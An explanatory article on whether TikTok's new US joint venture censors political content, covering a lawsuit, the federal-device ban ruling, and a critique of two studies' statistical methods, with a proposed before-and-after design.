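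These are allegations in a lawsuit, and all three people say the deal cost them money. Doe says he also lost his job because of it. But TikTok itself partly supported the claim about engineers in 2024, when it told the same court that new engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it.

The petition also contains evidence that outsiders can check. Apple's and Google's app stores listed a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app, and its Apple identification number was the same as in Russia, Iraq and several other countries. This shows that Americans download the same app as people elsewhere, but videos are ranked on servers, so the listings can't establish who ranks them.

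A 2022 law bans TikTok from federal devices, along with successor apps "developed or provided" by ByteDance or a company it owns. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), dated 16 July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban no longer applied. It interpreted "owned" as holding a controlling stake, so ByteDance's 19.9% was not enough, and argued that nobody would say an ordinary shareholder owns Meta. Its main source for how the joint venture operates was a letter from the venture's general counsel.

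Masnick (2026) objects in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* that the law, read plainly, still covers the app. The lawyers' reading of "owned" is defensible, but their reading of "developed" is harder to accept. They reasoned that ByteDance had not developed the current app because the joint venture was retraining the algorithm. Retraining changes what a model has learned, but ByteDance engineers wrote the software around it. Nikolas Behar, a cybersecurity expert at the University of San Diego, told PolitiFact that the code is still made in China.

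The general counsel's letter and Doe's account also conflict less than they appear to. According to the letter, ByteDance's staff are not allowed to "directly" access or retrieve data from the secured American system. Doe alleges that the joint venture's staff run the searches and pass on aggregated results, which could happen without direct access by ByteDance's staff.

The budget office accepted the legal advice. On 10 August, its director withdrew the government's instructions for enforcing the ban and told agencies they could use TikTok on their devices (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). Each agency can still forbid the app.

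### The complaints of late January

The suspicions in January were about Trump rather than China. Users pointed to the political ties of Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, who had once hosted a fundraiser for Trump. According to the petition, Susquehanna's founder had given $16 million to a pro-Trump political fund and General Atlantic's chief executive had given $1.25 million.

Some users said they couldn't post videos criticising Trump or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or that the videos got no views. Others accused TikTok of suppressing posts about Alex Pretti, a protester shot in Minneapolis, or said politics had largely disappeared from their For You feeds. TikTok also reportedly blocked the word "Epstein", the name of the late sex offender, in private messages. TikTok denied changing anything and blamed a server outage.

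Eight researchers tested these claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*. They counted public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained political keywords, such as "ice", "alex pretti", "trump" and "epstein", or placebo keywords, such as "recipe" and "oscar". A new owner who wanted to please Trump would have no reason to hide posts containing the placebo keywords.

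The researchers found no large drop in political posts when the joint venture took over. Posts on every subject fell almost to zero on the morning of 25 January and recovered about a day later. Total views collapsed at the same time and then began to rebound. A severe winter storm was cutting power across parts of the eastern United States that weekend, and three of Oracle's data centres are in Ashburn, Virginia, which was in the storm's path.

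An outage could also explain some of the odder complaints. The petition cites reports of videos that appeared to have no views and of feeds full of Russian videos. A user who had just posted about ICE and saw zero views could easily mistake the fault for censorship.

This is good evidence against a site-wide block on political subjects. It is much weaker evidence against a selective one, because the keywords don't distinguish between posts for and against ICE. Suppose 10,000 videos a day mention ICE and 7,000 criticise it. If TikTok hid one in ten of the critical videos, the total would fall by only 7%, which would be easy to miss among ordinary daily changes. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed suppression of this kind.

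The team also could not see anyone's personalised feed, so it could not directly test the complaint that politics had vanished from For You. Total views could stay level even if TikTok showed videos about ICE to fewer Democrats and more Republicans. The team asked readers to donate their TikTok data so it could look into this.

The timing also limits the analysis. Only three days separated the sale from the outage, and the data end four days after it. If the joint venture retrained the algorithm later in the year, the January figures couldn't show the result.

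The researchers warn that careless accusations can do harm, because if people will accuse a company of favouring the government whatever it does, the company has less to lose by actually favouring it.

### Half a million observations of 67 accounts

Ibrahim and Girmay looked for suppression of particular viewpoints after the sale. They chose 67 accounts, with between about 2,500 and 22 million followers, that took one side or the other on Trump, ICE, or Israel and the Palestinians. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they used software to record the public view counts of the accounts' 2,753 videos every hour, collecting more than half a million observations. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

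When the researchers pooled the hourly observations, anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos seemed to get less reach. They calculated odds of more than 10¹⁴⁰ to 1 against this happening by chance, but the odds were that high because they counted each hourly reading as new evidence, even though a reading at 3 pm mostly repeats the one at 2 pm.

A small invented example shows why this matters. Four accounts, all with the same number of followers, have each posted one video.

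| Account | Side | Views |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pro | 900 |
| B | Pro | 400 |
| C | Anti | 700 |
| D | Anti | 300 |

The pro side averages 650 views and the anti side 500. Of the six ways to split the four accounts into two pairs, four produce a gap of 150 or more in one direction or the other, so chance alone would usually produce a gap this large.

Suppose a researcher checks the videos every hour for 100 hours, and the counts don't change. She has 400 observations instead of four, and a standard test that treats them as independent would put the odds of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in a billion. But she learned nothing after the first hour, because she still has only four accounts, and A may be funnier than the others.

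In the real data, 98% of the variation in reach was between different videos and 2% was between readings of the same video, so the 173,050 readings on the three subjects contained about as much information as 963 independent ones. Even those came from a few dozen accounts, and videos from one account tend to resemble each other.

Ibrahim and Girmay demonstrated the error by randomly shuffling the accounts' political labels 3,000 times. Shuffling removes any real link between a viewpoint and its reach, so a sound test should find a significant gap about 5% of the time. The pooled test found one 95% of the time, while the test that compared accounts found one 4% of the time.

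### Why one side still looked suppressed

Counting readings as independent makes a gap look more certain than it is, but it doesn't create the gap. The gap came partly from differences between the accounts. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and in this group, accounts with more followers got hardly any more views. If two accounts get the same number of views but one has 3.6 times as many followers, that account gets 72% fewer views per follower. It therefore looks suppressed, even though TikTok has shown both accounts' videos equally often.

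The age of the videos had a similar effect. The researchers typically began tracking pro-Palestinian videos within an hour of posting, but pro-Israel videos more than five days after posting. Many of the hourly readings therefore compared new pro-Palestinian videos with pro-Israel videos that had been collecting views for days. Most videos from the pro-Palestinian accounts were also in Arabic, so they had a different potential audience.

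Ibrahim and Girmay took each video's highest reach and summarized each account with one typical value to avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. They then compared every account on one side with every account on the other. Their results can be converted into the chance that an account on the first side has greater reach than one on the second, where 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Accounts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
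|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Trump against anti-Trump | 17 and 14 | 54% | 33% to 75% |
| Pro-Israel against pro-Palestinian | 13 and 12 | 53% | 30% to 76% |
| Pro-ICE against anti-ICE | 6 and 5 | 54% | 17% to 87% |

All three estimates are close to 50%, but the intervals are wide. The data are consistent with a pro-Trump account having greater reach than an anti-Trump one three times out of four. Ibrahim and Girmay say their study rules out moderate-to-large effects, but it rules out only large ones. They accept that the comparison on ICE, the subject of many of the January complaints, is inconclusive because it rests on 21 videos.

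A separate analysis of 355 videos from 37 accounts, adjusted for follower count and video age, estimated that pro-Trump videos got roughly 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with an interval from slightly fewer views to six times as many. The difference was not statistically significant, and a test better suited to so few accounts found weaker evidence of a difference. The result is not evidence of suppression, but the sample is too small to rule out a large gap in views.

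### Public counts and American feeds

The view counts are also a weak test of the new owners because they are worldwide totals, while the joint venture runs only the American feed. If half of a video's viewers were American and TikTok halved its reach in the United States, the total would fall by only a quarter. The effect could be even smaller for Arabic-language videos, whose audiences are probably mostly abroad.

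Ibrahim and Girmay found the clearest difference in how viewers responded. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the other side, though not noticeably more comments. The researchers think this fits an enthusiastic audience better than suppression. That is reasonable, but suppression could produce a similar pattern in public counts. If TikTok stopped recommending a video to strangers, a larger share of its remaining viewers would be the creator's own followers, who are more likely to press like, so reactions per view would rise.

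Since every observation dates from after the sale, the study can't show whether the new owners changed anything. Equal reach in April could mean that they left the feed alone, or that they removed a bias existing under ByteDance.

### What a before-and-after test would need

A sound test would start with recordings of real feeds from before 22 January. The accounts from the 2024 election audit provide one baseline, but it predates the sale by more than a year, and TikTok has since become better at catching fake accounts. Viewing histories that users download from TikTok could be more useful if they go back far enough. Researchers could then follow the same Democrats and Republicans before and after the sale, which they can't do with public view counts.

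They would also need a comparison group, because the news changed over the same months. ByteDance still runs TikTok in Britain, so British users' feeds could show what happened without a sale. The estimate would be

effect = (US after − US before) − (Britain after − Britain before)

Suppose videos criticising Trump fell from 40% to 31% of political videos in American feeds, and from 35% to 30% in British ones. The American share fell nine points, but the British share fell five without a change of owner, which leaves four points that the sale could explain. This assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the sale. British interest in Trump might fade faster than American interest, so it would help to compare Americans' TikTok feeds with their Instagram feeds as well.

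To test whether the sale changed the feed, researchers need to know both the date of the sale and when the joint venture began using a retrained algorithm. They should leave out the days around the outage. A change in January would suggest a different cause from a change that appeared only after retraining. Retraining could also shift the feed by accident, since a model that learns only from American users' data may rank foreign videos differently.

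The number of people matters far more than the number of videos. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of independent units, so halving it takes four times as many units. Reducing the 21-point margin in the Trump comparison to about five points would have taken around 500 accounts instead of 31. A study of feeds would need a similar number of users, and observing each one hourly would not make up for having fewer. Ibrahim and Girmay also recommend choosing the analysis in advance and publishing the results of every reasonable alternative, because 19 of the 24 versions they tried gave a "significant" gap, and not always in the same direction.

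If such a test found a shift, researchers would still have to rule out a change in what people posted, since creators who distrusted the new owners may have left. Comparing the feeds with all the videos posted on the same subjects would help to distinguish a change in posting from a change in recommendations. To find out whether anyone had ordered a change in recommendations, researchers would need the joint venture's dated records of changes to ranking weights, training data and moderation rules.
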